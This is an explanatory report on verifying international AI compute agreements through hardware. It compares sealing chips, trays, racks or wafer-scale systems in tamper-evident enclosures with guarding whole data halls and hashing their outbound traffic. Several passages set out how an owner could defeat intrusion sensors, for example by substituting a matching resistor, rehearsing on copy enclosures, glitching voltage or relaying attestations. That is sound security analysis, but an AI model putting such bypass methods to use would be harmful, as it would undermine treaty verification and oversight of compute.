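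A compromised switch would be especially damaging under Petrie and Aarne's scheme because each device uses a single session key for everything it sends, and every recipient holds that key. This suits AI, where one accelerator often sends the same data to many others. It also requires fewer keys. A rack where all 72 GPUs exchange data needs 72 session keys, compared with 72 × 71 = 5,112 if each sender used a separate key for each recipient. But an attacker who extracted the keys from one GPU in such a rack, or from one switch that adds up results for all of them, could read everything the 72 GPUs send and forge messages from any of them.

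Giving each pair of devices its own key would limit the damage to the compromised device's own traffic, but a sender would have to encrypt the same data separately for each recipient. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device periodically sign a running summary of what it has sent, using a private key that never leaves its enclosure. Recipients could then detect forged messages, but the attacker could still read the real ones.

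Encryption does not help if a compromised device mislabels its own output. In the earlier example of operation counting, a second device performs 1,000 operations on a result that took 2,000 and should label its output 3,000. If its owner has altered it to write 2,000, the encrypted link delivers the false label intact, with a valid tag.

### The cost of encryption on paper

Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost of encrypting links on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The authentication tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can send and receive 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so

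900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second.

The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. Encrypting all of its NVLink traffic would therefore take about 3 per cent of that capacity, or circuits that use a similar share of the chip's power and space.

The same method gives about 11 per cent for the H100's high-bandwidth memory, which moves about 3,000 GB/s. A chip-sized enclosure would normally avoid this overhead, because the memory sits in the same package as the GPU. The designer would incur it only to protect against someone who had opened the package. Petrie and Aarne give 0.5 per cent for PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server. Their printed formula mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, which would give 11 per cent, but the PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB/s that they use elsewhere gives 0.5 per cent.

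Blackwell has since doubled NVLink bandwidth to 1,800 GB/s per GPU. NVIDIA announced 3,600 GB/s for Rubin, although the current specification is 3,000 GB/s. Memory bandwidth has risen from about 3,000 GB/s to 8,000 GB/s on Blackwell and 22,000 GB/s on Rubin. At 3,600 GB/s, encrypting one Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or nearly 14 per cent of an H100's capacity.

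But arithmetic speed has grown faster than link bandwidth. NVIDIA quotes the speed of its newer chips in a 4-bit format, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the H100's. Between Blackwell and Rubin, however, the announced 4-bit training speed rose by a factor of 3.5 while the announced NVLink bandwidth doubled. The share of the chip's capacity needed to encrypt NVLink has therefore fallen by more than 40 per cent in one generation.

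These estimates are rough, and they cover only the arithmetic. They leave out the time that processors spend waiting for encrypted data.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing, from one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's confidential computing is the closest product on the market to sealed chips with encrypted links, although it lacks the physical enclosure. It began with single Hopper GPUs. The GPU and a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU agreed on keys and encrypted the data they exchanged over PCIe.

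For jobs that use several Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA introduced Protected PCIe, a mode that covers eight GPUs and four switches. According to the company's release notes, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted in this mode. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise this traffic and describes the design as an explicit trade of security for performance. A Hopper server in this mode would therefore need a tamper-evident boundary around all eight GPUs and the switches.

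Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The software came later than the chips. One user in the thread found that NVLink disappeared when they assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. A user later reported that encryption worked on eight-GPU servers with a newer driver, and NVIDIA now supports NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs.

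NVIDIA's protected groups are less flexible than those in Petrie and Aarne's scheme, where an operator can declare any set of connections. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running confidential workloads in containers require the operator to put every GPU on a server into confidential mode. If a job needs more than one GPU, the operator must also assign all of the server's GPUs to one virtual machine.

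Blackwell racks are harder to protect than Blackwell servers. The CPU in these racks, Grace, does not support confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's comparison with its successor, Vera. The host processors that send instructions to the GPUs in a GB300 NVL72 are therefore outside the protection.

As NVIDIA describes it, Vera Rubin closes this gap by making the whole rack a single trusted environment, with encryption between CPUs and GPUs, among GPUs and to other devices. A customer can ask for attestation of the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers, either through NVIDIA's online service or in a facility with no outside connection. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version for AI companies that want to run their models on dedicated machines in someone else's data centre without trusting its operator. Advocates of small enclosures want something close to this, with a cryptographic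 boundary around the whole rack and trays that technicians can still replace one by one.

Proving that all these parts belong together is still difficult. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, listed it among the open problems in the outline of a June conference talk. They are concerned about relay and substitution attacks, in which one device presents another's attestation as its own or takes the other's place. Under a treaty, an altered GPU in one building could present the attestation of a genuine GPU in another.

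### Measured slowdowns

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal speed with confidential computing switched on. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the tests behind this figure. The company ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and varied the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent across 14 settings, with an average loss of just under 4 per cent. Only two settings reached the advertised 98 per cent.

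The best outside evidence comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai, which is independent of NVIDIA but presumably benefits if confidential computing succeeds. They ran the same models from the same disks on one server with eight B200s, first with protection on and then with it off. With protection on, a large model took about 1.5 per cent longer to run on four GPUs and about 3 per cent longer on eight. With poorly chosen settings or unmodified software, the slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent.

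Most of that larger penalty came from the path between CPU and GPU, and little of it from NVLink. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sends a GPU. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for every step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the work for a step into a single command, the difference shrank to 4 per cent. Bulk data between CPU and GPU also moved at only about 10 GB/s, because a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. Better software and dedicated circuits could reduce both slowdowns, and neither is inherent in small enclosures.

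Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, which Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. During training, GPUs repeatedly have to combine their results before any of them can continue, so slower links leave them idle. This idle time makes the slowdown much larger than the 3 per cent that Petrie and Aarne calculated from arithmetic alone.

A developer would need 11 to 15 per cent more hardware to do the same training in the same time. That is well over the 5 per cent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think companies would bear under regulation, but within the 20 per cent they allow when senior leaders back the scheme. Since many proposed agreements would limit training, 11 to 15 per cent is probably the figure to use for planning. A wall around the whole rack would avoid most of this cost because NVLink could run unencrypted.

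Developers would lose some of their tools as well. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and precise timers on the GPU in confidential mode because both could leak information about protected data. Engineers who tune large training runs depend on these tools, and Petrie and Aarne's own design goals include not hindering development and debugging.

Confidential mode also blocks NVLink multicast, which lets a GPU send data once and have the switch copy it to several others. gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, a machine-written article, traces the claim of a very large slowdown to a ticket that the cloud company Verda posted on GitHub. A single ticket about one model and one software package is weak evidence for the size of the slowdown. The restriction itself is better established, since Asad and Grunseid list it as a known limit of the mode and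 found that at least one software routine has to use another method because of it.

NVIDIA's tests may understate the performance lost to the restriction, because the company ran its unprotected baseline without an optional feature for sharing memory among GPUs. That feature can use multicast to speed up exchanges between GPUs, so an operator who normally turns it on would lose more performance than NVIDIA's table shows.

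Multicast can work with encryption in principle. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, all recipients hold the same key for a given sender, so a switch could copy an encrypted message without decrypting it. If each pair of GPUs has a separate key, only one recipient can decrypt each encrypted message. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues expected NVIDIA to need pairwise keys, which may explain the restriction.

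All of these measurements come from servers with eight GPUs, so they cannot confirm NVIDIA's claim that a full Vera Rubin rack also runs at close to normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that the delay for each command rose from 12 to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs worked together under protection, so the slowdown may grow with the size of the group.

### Owners with physical access

Confidential computing and treaty verification have different adversaries. A cloud customer uses confidential computing to keep its data from the company that runs the servers. In treaty verification, the adversary is the owner of the chips, who may have years to tamper with them and thousands of spares to ruin in the attempt.

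Gu and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describe the attacks NVIDIA's system is meant to withstand. The attacker may control the server's operating system, replace the GPU's firmware and intercept traffic between CPU and GPU. The threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package, which they describe as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An earlier version, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), explains that the GPU consequently does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory while running and relies on access controls to protect it.

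The protection also depends on the CPU, because anyone who takes over the protected virtual machine there has in effect taken over the GPU's work too. Gu and colleagues cite many published flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions. Researchers have also published physical attacks on confidential computing, and vendors generally exclude such attacks from their threat models, so the technology gives little assurance against a determined owner with the machine in its own building.

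None of this refutes the case for small enclosures, which has always included a physical barrier around each chip or tray. Confidential computing supplies the encrypted links and the attestation, but it cannot replace that barrier. Someone would still have to develop an enclosure that keeps the owner away from the chip, fits a product that gives off over a kilowatt of heat, and works on tens of thousands of units. An owner who wanted a large amount of unmonitored computing would then have to breach many of these enclosures.

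NVIDIA's system is also hard to audit because much of it is secret. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, talks and modified drivers. They found some unencrypted control data and reported their findings to NVIDIA. The company also burns the signing key into each GPU and publishes the reference values that verifiers check the GPU against. A rival state might reasonably refuse to base a treaty on trust in one American company, which is why Petrie and Aarne want an open guarantee processor and key tables from several parties.

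### Wafers as a limiting case

Nobody can seal the parts of a Cerebras wafer separately, because they are one piece of silicon. Encrypting the links inside it would also be impractical. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting the 53,500 TB/s that Cerebras lists for a CS-4 wafer would require about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the full 8-bit capacity of about 2,000 H100s.

A wafer can therefore only be sealed as a whole package, meaning either the wafer with its cold plate and the circuit board pressed against it, or the CS-4 "backpack" that contains them. In some ways a wafer suits the small-enclosure approach better than a GPU does, because its heaviest traffic never leaves the silicon and its external links carry only 0.3 TB/s in each direction. Encrypting both directions would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than encrypting the NVLink traffic of a single H100.

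Like NVIDIA's switches, the SwarmX network around Cerebras's wafers computes on the data it carries. It would have to decrypt the wafers' training results to combine them, so its servers would also need keys and enclosures.

Repair is also less convenient. When a GPU fails in a sealed tray, the operator replaces four GPUs. The smallest sealed unit of a wafer-scale system contains an entire wafer, plus the cooling and power conversion if the wall surrounds the backpack. A fault in any of these could put the whole unit out of use.

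## The case for sealing the whole rack or wafer-scale system

Sealing an NVL72 tray by tray takes 27 enclosures and encryption on every NVLink connection. A single enclosure around the rack would replace all 27 and keep the NVLink traffic inside, so the guarantee would not depend on encrypting it. Petrie and Aarne do not favour a particular size, but they see speed of deployment as the main advantage of a large enclosure.

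### Fitting a standard rack

A chip-sized enclosure has to fit around one accelerator and its cooling, so its designers need the manufacturer's help and must redo much of the work for each new product. A rack-sized enclosure only has to fit around a cabinet. Petrie and Aarne suggest matching a standard format such as MGX, the open rack design that the NVL72 uses. If the next machine keeps the format, the same enclosure could probably fit it with few changes. It might also fit racks already installed, including those in countries that cannot buy the newest chips. Google's TPU racks follow Google's own design and would need a separate enclosure.

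Petrie and Aarne's roadmap allows 2 to 10 person-years for adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators, and aims for something operators could deploy within one to three years. That is a short schedule for work with little record of success. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice, and lists adapting it to state-of-the-art AI hardware as an unsolved problem.

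Some operators may also want rack enclosures to block radio emissions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting AI models from very capable attackers, calls for shielded rack enclosures around the systems that hold the protected models and refers to NSA 94-106, a US specification for this kind of shielding. Shielding does not detect intruders, but a cabinet built this way would already have continuous metal walls and filtered openings, and a designer could add sensors to it.

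A disadvantage of a rack enclosure is that nobody can seal it until the rack is complete, whereas a manufacturer can enclose a single chip early, before many people have handled it. The verifier would therefore need separate evidence that all the GPUs and switch chips (72 and 18 in a GB300 rack) were genuine and unaltered when the rack was sealed.

Sealing the whole rack avoids most of the slowdown from encrypted links and lets the switches keep adding up results and copying messages without enclosures of their own. In a GB300 rack, the enclosure would also surround the Grace CPUs, which NVIDIA's confidential computing does not protect.

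Leaving the links unencrypted makes the guarantee depend on a single barrier, the sealed enclosure. Anyone who gets through it undetected can read or alter the traffic on any of the 1,296 NVLink connections.

### How an enclosure detects intruders

The oldest method uses a conductive mesh. A thin track runs back and forth across the enclosure wall, and a circuit inside continuously measures its resistance. If a drill cuts the track, the resistance jumps and the circuit erases the device's keys. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the version in IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, which are plug-in cards for servers. A flexible sheet wraps around the card, and hard resin covers the sheet. The sheet has four layers of tracks, which are no more than 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. Each card has a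 different track layout, so an attacker who has mapped one card cannot rely on that map for another.

A battery has to keep this circuit running from the factory onwards, including during shipping. Heat and vibration can set off false alarms, so manufacturers typically ship such cards by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) add that a circuit that uses little enough power to run on a battery cannot also take very sensitive measurements. A rack has more room for batteries than a card. A monitor that draws 10 watts would use about 1.7 kilowatt-hours during a week-long power cut, roughly what three car batteries hold.

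An attacker who finds out a track's resistance can also connect a matching resistor in its place and then cut the track without changing the reading. Immler and colleagues therefore measure capacitance, the amount of charge that two nearby conductors hold at a given voltage. Their cover has 16 electrodes running one way and 16 running the other, which cross in 256 regions. A hole changes the capacitance of several regions at once, and the values are so small that an attacker would struggle to imitate them.

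The device also uses the cover as a physically unclonable function (PUF), deriving a key from the same measurements, so drilling the cover destroys the key even while the power is off. At startup, the device checks the tracks for breaks and short circuits, then derives the key from the pattern of capacitances and decrypts its stored secrets. It keeps measuring while it runs so that it can erase the decrypted secrets if an attack begins. One cover has a theoretical randomness of 704 bits, far more than a typical 256-bit key requires. A rack-sized wall would need no more randomness than that, so the difficulty in scaling up is manufacturing the wall and measuring it reliably.

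Radio sensing works on the space inside the wall. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas in a metal case and sent signals from one to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so a new object or an open lid changes what arrives. If a signal's strength at one frequency was *a* when the case was known to be intact and is *b* now, the change at that frequency is

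1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

At each frequency, this measure is 0 if the signal has not changed and 0.2 if it has doubled or halved. The monitor averages the measure over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. The wall needs no fine tracks, and an inspector could record a new reference after an authorised opening.

In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) rotate the mesh, which makes it much harder to manipulate, so the mesh can be less sensitive. A cage probably couldn't spin around a whole rack, because about 120 cables and pipes would have to pass through it. A small rotating module inside the rack might still protect the guarantee processor.

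All of these prototypes are much smaller than a rack:

| Prototype | Method | Size | Intrusion it was built or tested to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible cover, Immler and colleagues | Capacitance and PUF | 14 × 14 cm | Holes at least 0.3 mm wide |
| Empty metal box, Staat and colleagues | Radio | 60 × 31 × 11 cm | 0.1 mm needle, 16 mm deep |
| Running server, Staat and colleagues | Radio | 45 × 76 × 9 cm | 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep |
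| Desktop computer, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* | Radio with a programmable reflector | 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm | 0.3 mm needle, 20 mm deep |

### From a circuit board to a rack

A rack 2.2 metres high, 0.6 metres wide and 1.1 metres deep, about the size of an NVL72, has a surface area of 8.8 square metres, roughly 450 times that of Immler and colleagues' cover. They say their pattern can be extended by adding electrodes, but that defects over a large area reduce the share of usable covers and raise the cost. If 99 per cent of covers at the present size had no broken or shorted tracks, a single sheet 450 times as large would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being free of such defects.

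A manufacturer would therefore have to build the wall from many panels, and each joint is a place to attack. The rack's outer edges alone total nearly 16 metres. Immler and colleagues attach their covers with adhesive and screws. They also mention a secure seam, but their study doesn't cover its design. A rack also needs at least one large panel or door so that builders can install the trays. The covers on one HP coprocessor press electrical contacts together, so prying a cover open breaks the circuit. The same principle could work on a door, although an attacker might find a way to hold the contacts closed.

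A rack's wall could be less demanding than a card's in one respect, because an attacker who drills through it still has to reach something useful. Immler and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a fine drill can cut to a depth of about 15 times its diameter, so a 0.3 millimetre drill reaches 4.5 millimetres. If the nearest useful chip is 10 centimetres behind the rack's wall, a drill would have to be nearly 7 millimetres wide to cut into it, and a much coarser mesh would detect a drill that size. The rule applies only to drilling, and a thin needle or optical fibre could go further through a small hole.

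Existing products suggest that larger boundaries tend to have weaker sensors. According to Staat and colleagues, the boundary of Amazon's key-management appliance is its entire chassis, and a switch inside erases the keys when somebody removes the cover. The appliance has the second-highest of the four physical security ratings under the US standard FIPS 140, one below IBM's mesh-wrapped card. Staat and colleagues consider simple switches inadequate against sophisticated attackers and describe protecting larger systems as an open issue.

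Radio sensing is the most promising method for large spaces, but it had trouble even in a single server. In the server that Staat and colleagues tested, needles could reach 170 places, about 30 per cent of which were in a region that metal parts shaded from the antennas. They left this region out of later tests and said that protecting it would take more antennas. At the same density of antennas, a rack with 47 times the server's volume would need nearly 100. Staat and colleagues also got satisfactory, though less accurate, results from radio chips that cost under five dollars each, so the equipment need not cost much.

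The layout of a rack matters more than its volume. An NVL72 is a stack of metal trays, and antennas in the cabinet could not detect changes inside them. A designer could put antennas in every tray or monitor only the space between the trays and the outer wall, which might be enough because an intruder would have to cross that space to reach a tray. But Staat and colleagues found that the method is least sensitive close to metal surfaces, where a needle had to go in about 10 millimetres before it made a noticeable difference. A narrow gap might therefore be hard to monitor.

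Fans and heat make tampering even harder to detect. The received signal in the server changed sharply when the fans started, then rose and fell with the processors' workload. To compensate, Staat and colleagues took 300 measurements under varying load before the test and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. The monitor could then distinguish needles from normal operation for most of a ten-day test, but at a few points their readings overlapped and it could not have detected the needle. A GB300 rack has 144 fans in its compute trays and far larger swings in power than the test server. Vera Rubin's fully liquid-cooled trays should be easier to monitor.

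Temperature also affects meshes. IBM specifies one of its coprocessors for operation between 10 and 35°C, while an NVL72 accepts cooling water at 45°C. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that these designs have to respond to small attacks but ignore normal changes in their surroundings. A threshold low enough to catch every attack will sometimes cause false alarms.

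A false alarm does more harm in a larger enclosure, even though a rack has less wall than its 27 trays combined. A tray with the footprint of Staat and colleagues' server and half its height has about 0.8 square metres of surface, so 27 of them have about 21 square metres, compared with 8.8 for the rack. If false alarms are equally likely on every square metre, sealing the trays would produce more of them, but each would affect at most four GPUs, while an alarm on the rack would affect all 72. On these figures, false alarms would put about 11 times as many GPUs out of action in a sealed rack as in sealed trays. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection if the enclosure only records suspected intrusions, and to the loss of the rack if the enclosure destroys its contents.

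Radio sensing has a further problem when the adversary owns the machines. Staat and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot predict how an intrusion will change the signal, but Shaygan Tabar and colleagues argue that a determined attacker could build a copy of the enclosure, practise on it, and then transmit a false signal to hide the intrusion. An owner with thousands of identical racks would already have many copies to practise on.

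Staat and colleagues use a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which the monitor can switch between two states. The panel changes how radio waves travel inside the case, and the attacker does not know which setting the monitor is using. With 7 gigahertz of bandwidth and one fixed setting, the monitor detected the needle at all 250 positions tested. With 20 megahertz, it missed the needle at 77 per cent of them. Trying 50 random settings of the reflectors reduced this to between 36 and 70 per cent at the same frequency. That is still high, so a rack would probably need either the wider band or a carefully chosen setting. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype used only metal probes. Plastic and ceramic tools could be harder to detect.

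### Coolant, power and air

A GB300 rack running at 135 kilowatts loses about 120 kilowatts of heat to liquid and the rest to air. As with a single chip, either the coolant or only its heat can cross the wall. For designs where the coolant crosses, Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer that lets the liquid through but blocks tools. A whole rack's coolant would flow through it at nearly 200 litres a minute, so the layer would have to be fairly open and someone would have to keep it from clogging.

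If the coolant circulated in a closed loop inside the enclosure, a heat exchanger at the wall would separate it from the liquid outside with thin metal plates, and no pipe would lead from outside to the chips. Data centres already use similar heat exchangers between the building's water and the liquid that cools the racks. The inner loop would need its own pump inside the enclosure, which would be awkward to repair, and the heat exchanger would leave the coolant slightly warmer than the water outside. If the difference were 5°C, the operator would need to supply water at 40°C instead of 45°C, which is easy in most climates.

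Air needs much larger openings. To remove 13.5 kilowatts with a temperature rise of 15°C, fans have to move about 0.75 cubic metres of air every second. At 2 metres per second, that takes nearly 0.4 square metres of open vent, more than a quarter of the front of the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to monitor the foam's shape. Radio sensing can still work if the enclosure has small holes. Staat and colleagues drilled 636 holes, each 2.5 millimetres wide, in their server's lid, with a negligible effect on its shielding because the radio waves were much longer than the holes were wide. A designer could also avoid vents altogether by putting a radiator inside the enclosure to transfer heat from the air to the coolant loop, which would then have to carry about 11 per cent more heat.

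Power can cross the wall before or after conversion to low voltage. If the power shelves stay inside, six or eight ordinary supply cables cross the wall, but the enclosure also holds power supplies that technicians would otherwise replace separately. If the shelves move outside, the wall needs an opening for a thick copper bar that carries about 2,700 amperes at 50 volts. NVIDIA's rack has this bar along the rear, so moving the shelves would require a redesign.

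In either arrangement, the owner controls the electricity outside the enclosure and could disturb the voltage to make a processor skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for voltage, radiation, lasers and rapid temperature change among the additional defences an enclosure might have. In a rack, a filter and a small battery on the guarantee processor's own power supply would probably help too.

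### The cost of a breach per accelerator

The main security objection to a large enclosure is that one successful breach gives the attacker more accelerators. If a breach costs *C* and the enclosure holds *N* accelerators, the attacker pays *C*/*N* for each. If getting into a sealed tray of four GPUs without leaving a trace costs $100,000, the attacker pays $25,000 per GPU. If a sealed rack of 72 costs the same to breach, that falls to about $1,400. To give equal protection, the rack would have to cost 18 times as much to breach, or $1.8 million.

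A larger wall of the same material is no harder to breach, so the rack's defenders would need better sensors or several layers. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining a large enclosure with protection on the chips themselves. Tampering with a chip's internal logic probably takes equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, and an outer wall would make it harder to get that equipment into position.

*C* also includes whatever the attacker has to do after getting in. If each tray has its own guarantee processor, the attacker may have to alter 18 trays one after another, which raises *C* for the rack accordingly. If a single processor at the wall controls the whole rack, bypassing it once may be enough.

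The factor of 18 assumes that attempts always succeed. If failed attempts destroy the accelerators, the size of the enclosure has less effect on the cost per GPU. Suppose each GPU is worth $50,000, each attempt costs $100,000, half of all attempts fail, and a failure destroys everything in the enclosure. On average, freeing one tray then takes two attempts, which cost $200,000 and destroy four GPUs worth another $200,000, so each of the four usable GPUs costs $100,000. Freeing a rack also takes two attempts costing $200,000, but the attacker loses 72 GPUs worth $3.6 million, so each usable GPU costs about $53,000. Freeing GPUs from racks is still cheaper, but by a factor of less than two.

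In general, if *s* is the chance of success and *V* the value of an accelerator, the expected cost per freed accelerator is

*C*/(*sN*) + *V*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

Only the first part depends on the size of the enclosure. The one-off cost of developing an attack also depends little on size, because the attacker can spread it over every accelerator freed. A large enclosure is therefore weakest when breaches are reliable and a failed attempt loses the attacker nothing beyond the attempt itself. This may be the case for an enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering, where the defence depends on inspectors finding the breach.

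None of these figures has an empirical basis, and Petrie and Aarne say a state's cost per device is difficult to estimate.

### Sealing a wafer-scale system

Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures using NVIDIA's racks and Google's TPUs as examples, and the prototypes above protected circuit boards, boxes and single computers. It is unclear whether anyone has published a tamper-evident design for a wafer-scale system, so what follows is an inference from what Cerebras has published about its hardware.

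A wafer may be the easiest large processor to enclose with existing methods. The WSE-3 is about 21.5 centimetres on a side, so a flexible cover of 30 by 30 centimetres would leave a margin around it. That cover would have less than five times the area of the covers that Immler and colleagues tested. They made 115 of those with standard commercial technology. A designer could put one cover on each side of the engine block (the stack of cold plate, wafer and circuit board at the centre of the machine) and protect the edges separately.

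The covers are difficult to seal because power and coolant have to pass between them. In a CS-4, each wafer and its supporting electronics draw about 43 kilowatts. At 54.5 volts, that means nearly 800 amperes entering a space not much larger than a chessboard, along with enough coolant to carry the heat away. The cold plate could help because solid copper is a barrier, but an attacker might try to get in around the pipe fittings.

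A wall around the whole CS-4 backpack would be larger but simpler, since the power supplies are already outside the backpack. Sealing a CS-3 would be more awkward, because its chassis contains the power supplies and pumps. Both systems have few data connections. The CS-3 has 12, so a designer could give each its own protected fitting.

Cooling a CS-3 leaves less temperature margin than cooling NVIDIA's rack, because the CS-3 needs its water at about 21°C. If a heat exchanger in the wall added 5°C, the data centre would have to supply water at 16°C, which would require chillers in warm weather. Piping the coolant directly through the wall would avoid this temperature rise but would leave the pipe as a possible way in.

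An attacker who breaches the enclosure of a wafer-scale system gains at least one whole wafer. Power use allows a rough comparison with GPUs. A CS-4 wafer draws about a third as much power as a GB300 rack, or about as much as 23 GPUs. On that basis, an enclosure around one wafer would have to cost nearly six times as much to breach as one around a tray of four GPUs, and an enclosure around a CS-4 rack of three wafers about 17 times as much. The comparison would change if one machine did much more useful work per watt than the other.

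A wafer gives an intruder fewer places to interfere than an NVL72, which has a backplane full of cables to tap. The intruder can reach only the wafer's power supply, control electronics and the few connections at its edge. A breach that gives control of those parts may therefore do more damage than one that gives access to a rack of separate GPUs, even if the outer walls are identical.

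## The case for securing the pod or data hall with guards, sensors and inspections

A sealed box around a TPU pod would have to enclose about 150 racks and the optical switches that join them. The alternative is to control the room. Guards and cameras monitor who goes in and what they touch, inspectors check equipment at random, and monitoring devices record the data on every cable that leaves the room. Technicians can still open the racks, because the guarantee depends on watching them rather than on keeping an enclosure shut.

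The most detailed version of this case is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. A sealed enclosure shows that nobody has altered hardware that was sound when the enclosure was closed, but Cankaya assumes that the owner's hardware may be malicious from the start. The verifier only needs to know that this hardware cannot communicate except through cables the verifier monitors. The perimeter therefore has to keep people out and stop data from leaving by any other route.

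### Whether to trust the chips

Supporters of large perimeters disagree most about whether a verifier can trust what the chips report about themselves. Of these supporters, Aarne (2025) relies on the chips the most. His conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation and confidential computing from single devices to a whole data centre. Tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access and verifiable access controls would show that nobody had interfered with the machines. He expects commercial demand to help, since an AI company could use such a system to show regulators continuously that it was meeting security requirements. But he says the protocols and physical security still need research, and that nobody can mandate such a system without precise standards.

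*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, treats security features in chips as one of six layers of verification. Two other layers use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data on a cable, and sensors such as power meters. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others.

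The chip layer would give a verifier the clearest view of a chip's work, but the RAND paper doubts that it would be secure. A verifier may distrust the chip's designer or manufacturer, and a flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are probably easier to secure, because they can be built for that purpose alone and added to existing machines. Both sides would vet these devices, and inspectors would examine a random sample of their tamper-evident enclosures. The paper counts cameras only as a supplement, among measures it considers too limited or too easy to get around on their own.

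Cankaya trusts chips the least, and would have each side treat any processor it had not made itself as untrusted, even after inspecting it. He notes that researchers have hidden malicious behaviour in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers, he adds, have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore recommends that the field give low priority to mutually trusted processors, which would include the open guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose. Seals and physically unclonable functions can help, but he would not rely on them alone.

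The guards' purpose depends on whether attestation is reliable. If it is, the chips' signed records already cover the work inside the hall, and the guards and cameras mainly have to show that nobody has tampered with the chips. If it isn't, the verifier has to get its evidence by monitoring the cables, and a single unmonitored cable can defeat the scheme.

### Recording what leaves the hall

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway forwards the traffic and computes hashes of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes and cannot be reversed to recover the data. Only the hashes go to the verifier.

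The owner needs to be sure that nothing else is sent with the hashes. A splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, divides the light that carries the hashes and sends one copy to the owner. The owner computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares the two sets. Each side therefore relies on its own processors, and the only parts both have to trust are simple optical ones that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

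The hashes commit the owner to a record it cannot later change. At any time afterwards, the verifier can pick some of them at random and demand the data behind them. In Cankaya's system, the owner delivers this data to a small, heavily guarded room inside its own facility. The owner, the verifier and a third party have each supplied a computer for this room. The three computers receive the same data, repeat the computation that supposedly produced it, check whether it complied with the rules and compare their results. A result leaves the room only if all three match. The owner fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches the hash. The parties have to investigate if the repeated computation gives a different output or the computers' results differ.

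Keeping the records is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the owner of 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

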